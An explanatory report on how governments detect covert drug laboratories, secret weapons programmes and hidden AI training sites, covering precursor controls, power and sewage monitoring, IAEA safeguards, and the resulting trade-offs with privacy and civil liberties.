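# Government monitoring of covert dangerous technology development and civil liberties

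## What counts as covert development, and what do governments look for?

Covert development means researching or building a hazardous technology while hiding the work from the authorities. Examples include a methamphetamine laboratory in a rented house and a uranium enrichment plant that a government has not declared to inspectors. AI is a newer case. Several groups of researchers have proposed international limits on training the most powerful AI systems, and such limits would give someone a reason to train one in a secret data centre.

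Police, customs officers, regulators, intelligence agencies and international inspectors search for covert development. They don't know at first where it is, so they examine purchases, power use, buildings or messages, most of which involve people who are doing nothing wrong. The number of such people they have to examine depends heavily on the technology.

Covert development can mean hiding a site or hiding what happens at a known site. A chemical factory may operate openly and still make nerve agent on one of its production lines.

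Covert developers may be individuals, organised private groups or states. An individual works on a small scale with little money, and the local police can search the premises if a court agrees. Organised groups, such as trafficking networks, armed movements and companies, buy more, need more space and employ people who might reveal the work. According to the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), smaller production sites in the European drug market probably supply local buyers, while larger ones also supply buyers outside the EU.

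A state is a different kind of opponent because it runs its own police, can refuse entry to everyone else's, and can pay for concealment. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, the US Congress's former technical advisory body, reports that Iraq spent many billions of dollars on its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, 10 to 20 times the cost of a minimal one. Part of that money went on secrecy, and Western intelligence agencies did not discover one of Iraq's main enrichment methods until after the war.

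*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) divides possible violators of an AI agreement along similar lines, into secret state projects, established developers and rogue researchers. The established developers are well known and mostly law-abiding, so monitoring them means checking what they do. The main difficulty with a secret state project is learning that it exists.

### The traces hidden work leaves

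A signature is an observable trace of hidden work. Most signatures come from what a project buys, the energy it uses, the waste it produces or the people who know about it.

Purchases are often the earliest trace of covert development. Drug makers need precursors, the chemicals that become part of the finished drug. EU states seized 64 tonnes of precursors and related chemicals in 2024, down from 178 tonnes in 2023, according to EUDA's *Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026). The agency attributes the fall to new international controls on some of these chemicals, but it also reports that producers keep switching to uncontrolled ones, so smaller seizures don't necessarily mean less production. Makers of nerve agents also need precursors, some of which are hard to buy.

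For AI, the purchase to look for is specialised chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to map three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. Reporters at Bloomberg also traced a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre to the hardware company Gigabyte, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026).

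Energy use is harder to avoid than a suspicious purchase, at least for large projects. Indoor cannabis growers run powerful lamps, which raise the electricity bill and warm the building. Some methods of enriching uranium also need a great deal of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips draw about 130 megawatts. It also notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce power on that scale, so a determined state might run a data center of that size without using the public grid.

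The pattern of the power draw can also be a sign of AI training. During training, chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging data, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes the regular ripple this causes in the current. The ripple is easier to detect beside the hardware than at the building's main meter.

Waste is most useful for finding chemical work. Belgium and the Netherlands reported 237 dumping sites for drug-production waste and equipment in 2024, all but 20 of them Dutch. Nerve agents and other chemical weapons leave breakdown products in soil and drains. Any one of these products may come from an ordinary commercial chemical, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that the full set from a given production process would be a clear signature. A data centre leaves no comparable residue. It gives off heat, noise, vibration and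 electromagnetic emissions, but detecting anything other than the heat mostly requires a sensor close to the building. Such sensors help to confirm a suspicion but are little use for searching a country.

People who know about a secret project may also report it. A landlord or a former partner may report a drug laboratory. For biological weapons, the Office of Technology Assessment put particular weight on agents, defectors and whistleblowers because there is so little physical evidence. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find secret AI projects, and suggests copying a US financial regulator's programme that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. The number of researchers who matter at the AI frontier is probably in the tens of thousands, which is small enough for this to be plausible. That may change if AI systems come to do most of the research, because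 a secret project would then need few human staff and so have few potential informants.

### Why dual-use goods make detection hard

Nearly all these traces have innocent explanations, because the goods behind them are dual-use, meaning they have both ordinary and harmful uses. Cold medicine contains an ingredient used to make methamphetamine. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and the same AI chips can train a dangerous system or answer customer queries.

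The Office of Technology Assessment's comparison of weapons shows that violations are easier to identify at nuclear sites than at chemical plants. Countries that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without being recognised as nuclear powers may not handle nuclear material at undeclared sites, except for narrow military uses such as submarine fuel. Finding such a site is therefore close to finding a violation. Civilian chemical plants are hundreds of times more numerous than nuclear facilities, and many could make a weapon agent. Their equipment looks much the same whether or not they do, so "intent cannot be inferred directly from capability," according to the study.

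Biological weapons development is even harder to detect. The study found no signature that clearly separates early work on an offensive agent from work on a vaccine against it, and a few kilograms of agent can matter militarily. According to the study, the small number of legitimate biotechnology sites made monitoring somewhat easier, but that was in 1993, and the industry has grown enormously since.

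In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) divide the problem into two parts. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When the two look alike, a state needs better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to catch cheating. The second is integration, or how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When it is used widely, inspections also expose a lot that the inspectors weren't looking for.

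Together, these factors explain much of the arms control record across the 24 weapon technologies Vaynman and Volpe examined. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, but the technology is confined to a niche, so states could accept close inspection of it. Drones and cyber weapons are also hard to distinguish from civilian technology, but they are widespread, and arms control has mostly failed there. Vaynman and Volpe write about states that fear for their military secrets, but their argument seems to carry over to domestic policing, where checking the buyers of a widely used product exposes the affairs of ordinary customers.

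### Watching a few people or watching many

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) presents an extreme thought experiment in which a battery, a piece of metal and some glass are enough to make an atomic bomb. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Banning such common materials would be hopeless, and a government trying to prevent explosions would be driven to paid informants, frequent raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring of whole communities. The bomb would be no more destructive than a real one, but everyone would be a possible suspect because everyone would own the ingredients.

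Real technologies fall between these extremes. An agency can concentrate on a few sellers, buildings and specialists when the work needs rare inputs or a large site. If the work needs only common goods and a small room, the agency has to monitor a great many people or accept that it will miss most covert projects.

| Hidden work | Rare inputs | Typical site | Whom a search has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
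| Nuclear weapon material | Yes | Usually large | A limited number of plants, suppliers and specialists |
| Chemical weapons | Some precursors | Factory, possibly a converted one | A very large number of ordinary chemical plants and buyers |
| Biological weapons | Few | Can be small | Laboratories, vaccine and drug makers, their staff |
| Synthetic drugs | Some precursors, often replaceable | House, shed or warehouse | Chemical buyers, pharmacy customers, tenants |
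| Large AI training site | Yes, specialised chips | Data centre drawing 10 megawatts or more | Hundreds to low thousands of data centres, plus other heavy power users |
| Small AI research cluster | A few chips | Container, office or spare room | Potentially millions of businesses, and some homes |

AI takes up two rows because its traces vary so much with the size of the installation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The paper cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed that level. An installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning, and its power draw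 does not stand out among those of the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone.

Satellites and power records therefore work fairly well at the top of the range and hardly at all at the bottom. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open analysis of satellite images and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than open researchers can, although a careful state may also make its sites harder to find.

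Smaller clusters still matter. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Governments can still find a small site if it uses a rare input that someone tracks from the factory. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored building. That would do little about chips already sold, and between hundreds of thousands and a few million of those have no publicly known owner.

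Governments can miss covert development even when conditions favour detection. Producing nuclear material leaves many signatures, yet inspectors and spies missed a large part of Iraq's programme. Nuclear sites are also few enough for states to afford to inspect them, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that it is unclear whether this will be true of AI sites.

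### Monitoring, inspection and limits on sales

Targeted monitoring means watching a person or site because of specific evidence about them, as when police tap a suspected dealer's phone. Bulk monitoring means collecting or searching data on many people without first suspecting any of them. A register of everyone who buys cold medicine is bulk monitoring, even if officers look up only a few names.

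The boundary between bulk and targeted collection is blurry in practice. A 2014 US presidential directive treated collection as bulk if it used no "discriminant", such as a name or search term. In *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), the National Research Council objected that, under this definition, collection using a discriminant as broad as "Syria" would count as targeted even though it would sweep in vast numbers of irrelevant people. The council preferred to call collection bulk if a significant share of the data concerns people who are not current targets, but conceded that "significant" is also vague.

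In 2016 David Anderson, then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, wrote that a government power can count as bulk even when a private company holds the records, provided the authorities can get at them later (quoted in *Surveillance by intelligence services*). Agencies value stored records because, once someone becomes a suspect, investigators can look up last year's calls only if somebody kept a record of them. The National Research Council concluded that no software can fully replace such records.

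Inspectors visit a known site that they have a right to enter and check what is happening there. This yields strong evidence, but the government must first know where the site is. Limits on sales act earlier, using licences, export bans or a short list of approved suppliers to keep materials and equipment from people who might misuse them. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not own the machines.

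Sales limits can spare the public much government monitoring because they put the burden on sellers. But they also tend to become a form of monitoring, because a seller who must refuse some customers has to identify all of them and usually keeps a record.

### The liberties at stake

The most obvious harm is to privacy, in records as well as in the home. Electricity data can show when a family sleeps, and pharmacy records can point to an illness. When the hazard is knowledge, monitoring also puts pressure on free inquiry and speech. Scher's list of possible checks on AI research includes reviewing papers before publication and running monitoring software on researchers' work devices. A scientist subject to such checks might drop a lawful project to avoid trouble. Scher warns that, without adequate safeguards, measures like these could serve political repression or suppress legitimate research,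 but sees little danger of that with whistleblower schemes.

An agency that decides whom to look at by nationality, neighbourhood or field of study risks treating people unequally. Due process is the right to learn of an accusation and contest it before an impartial decision-maker. It matters most to people who are wrongly flagged, and a search for something rare can flag many innocent people for each real case.

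The traditional protection against such monitoring is the warrant, a judge's authorisation to search a particular place or seize particular things. In the United States, a judge may issue one only on probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to expect evidence of a crime in the place to be searched. To get a warrant, the police must therefore already have a particular person or place in mind. An agency searching a region's power records for an unknown site has no address to give the judge and no evidence against most of the households in those records.

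## How do police find hidden drug laboratories, and does tracking ingredients work?

Police have searched for hidden drug laboratories for decades, so there is a record of what monitoring achieves. Most of the evidence concerns methamphetamine, a stimulant that people can make in small batches from cold medicine or by the tonne from industrial chemicals. Small and large producers buy from different sellers and leave different traces, and much of the monitoring aimed at small producers has had little effect on the large ones.

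### Wholesale chemical records

Precursor laws are meant to stop people from diverting chemicals from legal trade into drug production. The main US law on bulk sales, the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, took effect in 1989. Companies that make, import, export or distribute the listed chemicals must keep sales records, report losses and suspicious orders, and give at least 15 days' notice of large imports and exports. Investigators can inspect the records, stop a shipment or bar a customer. The companies hold the records, and most of the buyers listed in them are other businesses with an ordinary use for the chemicals.

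Producers adapt to such lists, and lawmakers then extend them. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) describes 26 regulations in the United States, Canada and Mexico, most of which closed a gap in an earlier rule or added a chemical that producers had switched to. For example, the 1989 law exempted medicines containing ephedrine, a methamphetamine precursor. A 1995 law covered medicines in which ephedrine was the only active ingredient, and further rules in 1996 and 1997 dealt with medicines that combined it with other active ingredients.

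Authorities can sometimes spot diversion without seeing any customer's name. In 2005 Mexican officials saw that the country was importing more pseudoephedrine, a precursor found in cold remedies, than its legal manufacturers needed, and cut imports. The next year they went much further, registering customers in a central federal database, requiring monthly electronic sales records and giving themselves immediate access to those records on request.

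Once investigators suspect a supplier or a shipment, they can follow the goods. In two cases that reached the US Supreme Court, *Knotts* and *Karo*, agents hid radio beepers in containers of chemicals. European police recently did something similar on a much larger scale by investigating an import business that supplied illegal laboratories. According to World Border Congress' *24 industrial-scale labs dismantled in the largest-ever operation against synthetic drugs*, between February 2025 and January 2026 they identified 50 delivery locations, dismantled 24 industrial-scale laboratories and found 16 storage sites. That seems a good yield from more than 100 searches, given that people were trying to hide these sites. The operation also shows that bulk suppliers are worth watching, because one network can serve dozens of producers.

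Sales records contain little information about stolen chemicals or chemicals that no law covers yet. In 2024, thieves in the Netherlands took 27,000 litres of a chemical used to make heroin, nearly twice what police seized in the whole European Union that year, according to EUDA. Chemical suppliers also sell "designer" precursors, variants of controlled chemicals that are arguably still legal. The European Commission has proposed letting the EU ban whole families of these precursors at once, with an exception for research.

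### Pharmacy limits and sales logs

Retail rules apply to people buying medicine. The US Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2006 limited each customer to 3.6 grams of ephedrine or pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams a month. Shops had to keep the products behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check photo identification, and record each buyer's name, address and purchase in a logbook. Some states had already gone further. Texas set a minimum age of 16, and Mississippi allowed shops to keep some products on open shelves only near the cashiers or under video surveillance.

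With paper logbooks, police have to compare books from several shops to find out whether someone bought the same medicine at more than one. An electronic log makes the comparison easy. In 2005, the Australian state of Queensland introduced one called Project STOP, which linked pharmacies' records of pseudoephedrine sales. Australia extended it nationally in 2007, and reporting became mandatory in 2008.

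In both systems, nearly everyone recorded is buying medicine for a cold or an allergy, and the logs are only useful against people who make drugs from shop-bought medicine.

Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 required a prescription instead. Every patient who wants the medicine then needs an appointment and a doctor's approval, and the medical system holds the record.

### Electricity, heat and smell

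Electricity records are mainly useful for finding indoor cannabis, because the lamps used to grow it need a lot of power. The utility measures how much each customer uses, sometimes hour by hour, and investigators look for homes that use far more than their neighbours. They can ask about one suspected address or search a whole district, as in Sacramento, where the utility gave police the names of heavy users. A small methamphetamine laboratory needs much less power, so its bill may look normal.

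Thermal cameras measure the heat that escapes from a building. Police hold the images themselves and can take them from the street, though the US Supreme Court restricted this in *Kyllo*. Neighbours or passing officers may also smell solvents or cannabis, which requires no equipment and creates no stored data on anyone until somebody complains.

All three signs have become less useful where growing cannabis is legal. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA)'s *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025) describes growers who use state licences to hide illegal growing. Licensed farms also smell of cannabis and run powerful lamps, so officers have to find out whether a farm is exceeding its quota or selling across state lines. Illegal sites are also numerous. Californian teams removed plants from 855 in three months of 2024, and eleven EU countries together dismantled about 4,000 over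 the whole year.

### Sewage

Making a kilogram of MDMA (ecstasy) produces 6 to 10 kilograms of waste, and making a kilogram of amphetamine produces 20 to 30, according to figures cited in *Retrospective suspect and non-target screening combined with similarity measures* (Reymond, Emke and colleagues, 2022). Some producers pour this waste down the drain, so chemists can test sewage for the drug, leftover ingredients and by-products of manufacture. The treatment plant's operator controls the samples, which contain sewage from everyone whose drains lead there but don't identify any particular person.

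*Wastewater-based epidemiology generated forensic information* (2018) describes an investigation into why the treatment process failed at a small Dutch wastewater plant. Investigators found abnormally high amounts of amphetamine in the incoming water, along with a precursor and by-products specific to one production method. These chemicals showed that the amphetamine came from discarded production waste and not just from users' urine. The waste had caused the failure. The investigators suggested that such chemical profiles could help to locate production sites in the area whose drains feed the plant.

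A catchment can be very large; the Eindhoven plant that Reymond and colleagues studied serves about 450,000 people. They analysed 235 samples taken between 2016 and 2018, each combining about 200 small portions collected over 24 hours. In 2016 the sewage carried an average of 566 grams of amphetamine a day, 10 to 25 times as much per resident as in other European cities. On one day in July 2018 it carried almost 34 kilograms of MDMA, compared with a daily average of about 1.2 kilograms.

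Police can learn from these results that somebody tipped production waste into Eindhoven's sewers, and on which day, but not on which street. Sampling further up the pipes could narrow the search, but only if more waste came through while the equipment was in place. Even then, police might only trace the waste to a drain some distance from the laboratory, since Reymond and colleagues mention car washes among the places where people have dumped waste. The researchers also chose the boundary between normal drug use and dumping by judgement, and made no allowance for weekends or festivals, when people take more drugs. That could matter for a small spike, though it hardly matters for one of 34 kilograms.

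Small laboratories produce much less waste than large ones, so an Oklahoma team tested whether it could be detected in sewage. For *Detection of one pot methamphetamine laboratory byproducts in wastewater* (2020), the researchers made methamphetamine by a common small-batch method and, with the help of local authorities, poured the waste into a semi-isolated stretch of a town's sewer. Downstream they detected methamphetamine, two precursors and a by-product of manufacture. The by-product is probably the most useful sign of a laboratory, because people who use methamphetamine or take cold medicine also excrete the other substances. But the researchers knew exactly when and where the waste had entered the sewer, and the semi-isolated stretch made it easier to detect. The experiment shows that detection is possible, but not that the method could find a laboratory in a city.

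Sewage testing at a treatment plant is one of the least intrusive kinds of bulk monitoring because it reveals almost nothing about any individual. Midgette and Reuter, in *The Dynamics of US Drug Markets*, recommend it simply as a way to measure drug use, because US data on this are poor. Sampling closer to people's homes reduces privacy. A sample from one building's drain could reveal what its few residents take, including prescribed medicines, but it is also the most likely to locate a laboratory.

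### Informants and accidents

Informants, such as a landlord or one of the laboratory's own workers, can give police an address, which sewage tests can't. The DEA has an online form for tips. Police then hold information about particular people, and the informant may be mistaken or have a grudge.

Police find some laboratories without any monitoring because they catch fire or explode. The Oklahoma researchers note that the small-batch method is highly flammable, and that a laboratory using it may otherwise go unnoticed for a long time. Police therefore probably find a disproportionate share of the careless producers. They also find dumped waste by chance, although it may be far from the laboratory that produced it.

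Published counts do not show what share of laboratories police find by each method. EUDA's counts give the drug and the country but not how police learned of the site, and the American totals are no more informative. Researchers have therefore judged ingredient controls mostly by changes in drug markets.

### The 1995 methamphetamine shortage

In mid-1995 US authorities shut down a company that was diverting methamphetamine precursors, which disrupted the supply. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that this disruption tripled the price of methamphetamine and cut its purity from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, treatment admissions fell by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent.

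Felony arrests for methamphetamine also halved, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. A government could therefore defend the operation on health grounds, but not as a way to reduce those crimes.

The shortage was temporary. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen. Still, hospital admissions were halved for several months, which is a considerable benefit, and this was achieved by acting against a supplier, without monitoring the public.

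There is some doubt about whether the shutdown caused these changes. The federal law on ephedrine took effect in August 1995, within months of the shutdown, and other researchers have credited the law with very similar effects. They estimate that hospital admissions in California fell by 48 per cent, compared with Dobkin and Nicosia's 50 per cent. Two separate events are unlikely to have each halved admissions in the same state in the same year, so these studies are probably measuring much the same shortage.

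### What 37 interventions achieved

The broadest test is *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, a review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025). They searched 13 databases, screened more than 11,000 results and kept 26 studies. Two compared places with and without a new rule. The other 24 were interrupted time series, which track a measure such as price before and after a rule begins and test whether it shifts at that point. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to average their results, so they described them one by one.

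The 26 studies covered 37 interventions, and the reviewers judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. Broken down by type, the results favour action high in the supply chain:

| Target | Interventions | Judged effective |
|---|---|---|
| Companies diverting chemicals | 2 | 2 |
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |

The gap is probably wider than the table suggests, because the reviewers counted several retail rules as effective when police found fewer laboratories, even if the drug was as cheap as before. A fall in laboratory seizures could mean either that there are fewer laboratories or that police are finding a smaller share of them.

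Some of the successes were large. Heroin prices rose by 93 per cent after the 1989 law, and the effects on that market lasted two to five years. After Mexico shut down a pharmaceutical company in 2007, methamphetamine treatment admissions there fell by 56 per cent, and the share of Americans who had used the drug in the past year fell by 35 per cent. Most surprisingly, studies linked a 2006 US rule on one cocaine-processing chemical to a doubling of the US cocaine price and to lower use for at least seven years.

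Giommoni and colleagues found three reasons for the failures. Some rules controlled chemicals that producers weren't using. A 2005 US rule, for example, covered mixtures containing a heroin ingredient, but heroin makers mostly used the pure chemical. Other rules affected small producers who supplied little of the market. In the remaining cases, traffickers found new suppliers or routes. When the Czech Republic tightened its rules in 2009, traffickers bought precursors in neighbouring countries, and neither arrests nor hospital cases fell.

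Methamphetamine markets usually recovered fastest, within four months to two years, though a few indicators stayed down longer. The reviewers think this is because methamphetamine makers can change their chemicals or location more easily than heroin and cocaine producers can.

The reviewers considered the risk of bias reasonably low overall, but 7 of the 26 studies had a high risk that some other event had affected the results. Twenty of the studies come from the United States, and the most recent intervention dates from 2010. Many of the most striking findings come from a single team led by James Cunningham. Giommoni examined twelve of that team's studies and found that similar rules had oddly different effects, and that the team had neglected other explanations for sudden market changes.

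The cocaine result most needs checking. Cocaine everywhere comes from South America, so if a US chemical rule made it scarce, prices should have jumped in other countries too. Giommoni and colleagues suggest testing this. Until someone does, the finding is better treated as promising but unconfirmed. The methamphetamine shortages are better supported, since different teams found them in several kinds of data.

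### Fewer American laboratories, but no less methamphetamine

Police in the United States seize far fewer methamphetamine laboratories than they used to, but the country is not close to solving its methamphetamine problem. They seized 23,700 laboratories in 2004 and 60 in 2023, according to DEA (2024). Seizures by the regional task forces that the White House drug policy office (ONDCP) funds fell similarly, from 5,000 in 2012 to 34 in 2023, according to ONDCP's *High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas 2023 Efforts to Stop Methamphetamine Trafficking*.

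These counts are rough, though no counting problem could explain a drop from tens of thousands to dozens. Official tallies of laboratory "incidents" include waste dumps and seizures of chemicals or glassware, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *How many methamphetamine laboratories are seized nationwide?* Most entries in the DEA's published list of laboratory addresses come from other agencies, and the Justice Department hasn't verified them. The decline also wasn't steady. A DEA agent quoted by Police Magazine said that incidents rose by 39 per cent between 2008 and 2011, after the federal purchase limits and logbooks took effect.

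Most methamphetamine in the United States now comes from large laboratories in Mexico, and DEA says American producers can't match them for quantity or quality. Average purity is about 95 per cent. More than 98 per cent of the samples in DEA's 2023 analysis came from a production method that doesn't start with cold medicine, so tracking every pharmacy sale in America would miss nearly all of the supply. DEA gives a 2024 figure for only one kind of US laboratory, the conversion site, where traffickers recover methamphetamine smuggled in dissolved form. Police seized eight of these in 2024, down from 34 in 2023.

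A single seizure in Sinaloa shows the size of the foreign operations. It came to 16 tonnes of methamphetamine, the largest to date, according to *DEA destaca histórico decomiso de 16 toneladas de metanfetamina en Sinaloa* (Cruz, 2026). The DEA's own seizures totaled about 51 tonnes in all of 2024.

Precursor rules seem to have hastened the move. A reviewed study by Freylejer and Orr estimated that state limits on cold medicine raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 per cent. Growth in imports then offset 62 to 83 per cent of the price rise buyers would otherwise have faced. Midgette and Reuter add that the rules may have encouraged producers to innovate, and methamphetamine is now cheaper and stronger than in the early 1990s.

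Europe still has many laboratories of its own. EUDA's counts for 2024 cover sites that police and other authorities dismantled in EU countries:

| Drug | Sites dismantled, 2024 | Country with the most |
|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine | 252 | Czechia (184) |
| Amphetamine | 110 | Netherlands (33) |
| Synthetic cathinones (stimulants) | 63 | Poland (47) |
| MDMA | 59 | Netherlands (47) |
| Cocaine processing | 42 | Netherlands (24) |
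| Heroin cutting and packaging | 20 | Netherlands (15) |

The methamphetamine total barely changed from 250 in 2023, while the number of MDMA laboratories rose from 36 to 59. EUDA cautions against reading much into such changes, partly because nobody knows how much each site could produce, and one industrial laboratory may produce more than many kitchen laboratories combined.

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, may be a more encouraging example of international control, though none of the 26 reviewed studies covers it. Its purity in the United States fell during 2024. The DEA says this fits other signs that Mexican producers were struggling to get some precursors, after China controlled more of them and some Chinese suppliers became wary of selling them. The fall doesn't prove that the controls worked, because purity would also drop if dealers diluted the drug more heavily. Suppliers are also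 already offering substitutes for the controlled precursors.

### Catching producers or cutting off their ingredients

Purchase records can reduce drug production by leading police to buyers or by helping sellers refuse excessive orders. The second use intrudes less on privacy because a pharmacy can enforce a purchase limit without showing police its log, whereas police need customers' names to catch producers.

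No study measures how much each of the two contributed to the effect. Giommoni and colleagues point out that researchers have treated each law as a single package, even when it combined storage rules, purchase limits and record-keeping, and that none looked closely at enforcement. The only evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that cutting off ingredients accounted for more of the effect.

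Laboratory seizures fell four years in a row after the 1989 wholesale law, to 270 in 1993, according to DEA's *Clandestine Laboratory Seizures in the United States, 1993* (1994). If the law's records had mainly helped agents find laboratories, seizures should have risen, at least for a while. Fewer producers being able to get ingredients would explain the decline better than more arrests would, although a shift in police priorities could also have contributed.

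State pharmacy laws had similar results. A study of 35 states found that laboratory seizures fell by 36 per cent, with no change in methamphetamine arrests, consumption or price. If the logs had been catching many producers, arrests would probably have risen. The decline in laboratories was still a benefit, because home laboratories cause house fires and poison the people living there. But another study linked the state laws to increases of about 3 per cent in burglary and 4 per cent in larceny, which should count against the laws.

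The main evidence that tracking ingredients helps police find laboratories comes from Project STOP, which logs pharmacy sales of pseudoephedrine. Laboratory discoveries in Queensland fell gradually until 90 per cent of pharmacies had joined, then rose sharply. Arrests for supplying methamphetamine also increased after the scheme began. Both increases are consistent with the log giving police leads, but researchers also point to changes in policing, production methods and the number of small laboratories. A second study found no significant change in production offences. The log may well have led police to some producers, but there is little sign that it made methamphetamine scarcer in Queensland, since the drug could also come from elsewhere.

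Detection seems to have worked better against suppliers. The Mexican case of 2007 involved falsified import permits, and the European operation traced deliveries from an import business. In both cases, investigators examined the commercial records of a few companies that handled chemicals in bulk. Pharmacy logs, by contrast, record the names of a large part of the population to help find people who, in the United States at least, now make very little of the supply.

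Mississippi's experience suggests that a state can shut down small laboratories without giving police a list of customers. After the state began requiring prescriptions for pseudoephedrine in 2010, laboratory seizures fell by between 50 and 77 per cent, depending on the study, but the price of methamphetamine there didn't change.

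## How are states' secret weapons programmes found or missed?

A government that suspects another state of building a bomb can't ask a court for a search warrant, so it has to rely on what that state agrees to show, what satellites and sensors detect, and what insiders reveal. Each of these sources has helped to expose a secret weapons programme but has also failed badly.

Treaties give inspectors some access. Almost every country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all but five of its members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The members that made this promise accept safeguards, which are the inspections, accounting and sensors that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to detect diversion of nuclear material. Governments also use their own satellites, sensors and signals interception, known as national technical means, which work without the other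 side's help. Governments often share what they learn with the IAEA.

### Counting nuclear material

Safeguards start with a state declaring its nuclear material. Inspectors then check that the amount that went into a plant matches the amount that came out plus the amount still there. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) gives the example of a plant making bomb-grade uranium. The plant starts with 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. It produces 4 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, containing 3.6 kilograms of uranium-235, and 996 kilograms of depleted uranium, containing the other 3.5. If the operator reports the same feed and waste but only 3 kilograms of product, about a kilogram of enriched uranium is missing.

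Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Measurements are never exact, so small discrepancies are normal. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough for a possible bomb. It aims to detect significant diversions with a probability of about 90 per cent, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025).

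South Africa gave inspectors an unusually good chance to test this method. It built six nuclear weapons during the 1980s, began dismantling them in 1990 and disclosed the programme in 1993. The government gave the IAEA a history of the programme, a list of the people involved and permission to inspect any relevant place. Inspectors easily confirmed that the declared uranium was in storage. They had much more difficulty establishing that South Africa had declared all of it, so they used the enrichment plant's old records to recalculate its output day by day. Their result matched the declaration to within 25 kilograms, about 5 per cent of the stock.

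The plant's accounts had understated how much uranium-235 was in the waste, so bomb material could have seemed to be missing. Inspectors measured samples of the waste and found the uranium-235 there. They did not measure all 370 tons because they thought the extra confidence wasn't worth the cost. Even with a small programme and a helpful government, the remaining uncertainty was about enough material for one bomb.

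In a large weapons programme, even a small percentage error in accounting can hide a lot of plutonium. Some reactors that make plutonium have graphite cores, in which neutrons gradually alter impurities such as titanium. By measuring the altered atoms, scientists can estimate how much plutonium a reactor made over its lifetime, reportedly to within 2 per cent. The United States made 76.4 tons of plutonium in such reactors at Hanford. An error of 2 per cent would be about 1.5 tons, enough for roughly 190 bombs at 8 kilograms each. Accounting can therefore give good assurance about a small programme, but it can't prove that a large nuclear power has hidden no plutonium.

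### Searching beyond the declared sites

Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors mostly visited places that the state had declared. After discovering what Iraq had hidden, the agency adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997 to give inspectors wider access. A state that accepts the protocol must also declare things such as uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared plants, usually with a day's notice. But the protocol applies only to states that agree to it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

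Inspectors wipe surfaces inside buildings with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which check them for microscopic particles of uranium and plutonium. The composition of a uranium particle shows how far it was enriched. In 1992, samples from North Korea indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, but it had declared doing so only once. In 2023, inspectors in Iran found particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at a plant where the declared level was 60 per cent.

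These swipe samples are effective because removing every particle from a plant is very hard. But particles also travel on equipment. When inspectors found highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, they eventually concluded that most of it had probably arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. The samples correctly showed that the uranium was there, but not that Iran had enriched it.

Satellites can help inspectors decide where to go. Purpose-built bunkers for nuclear weapons are distinctive from above, and thermal sensors can pick up heat from a reactor. But a state can disguise a building. Syria put a reactor inside an ordinary-looking structure at al-Kibar. Israel destroyed it in 2007, and US officials later relied heavily on photographs from inside it to show what it was. Allison and Herzog report early promise in software that searches thermal images for nuclear sites, but deliberate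 disguise still makes it hard to find them without human analysts.

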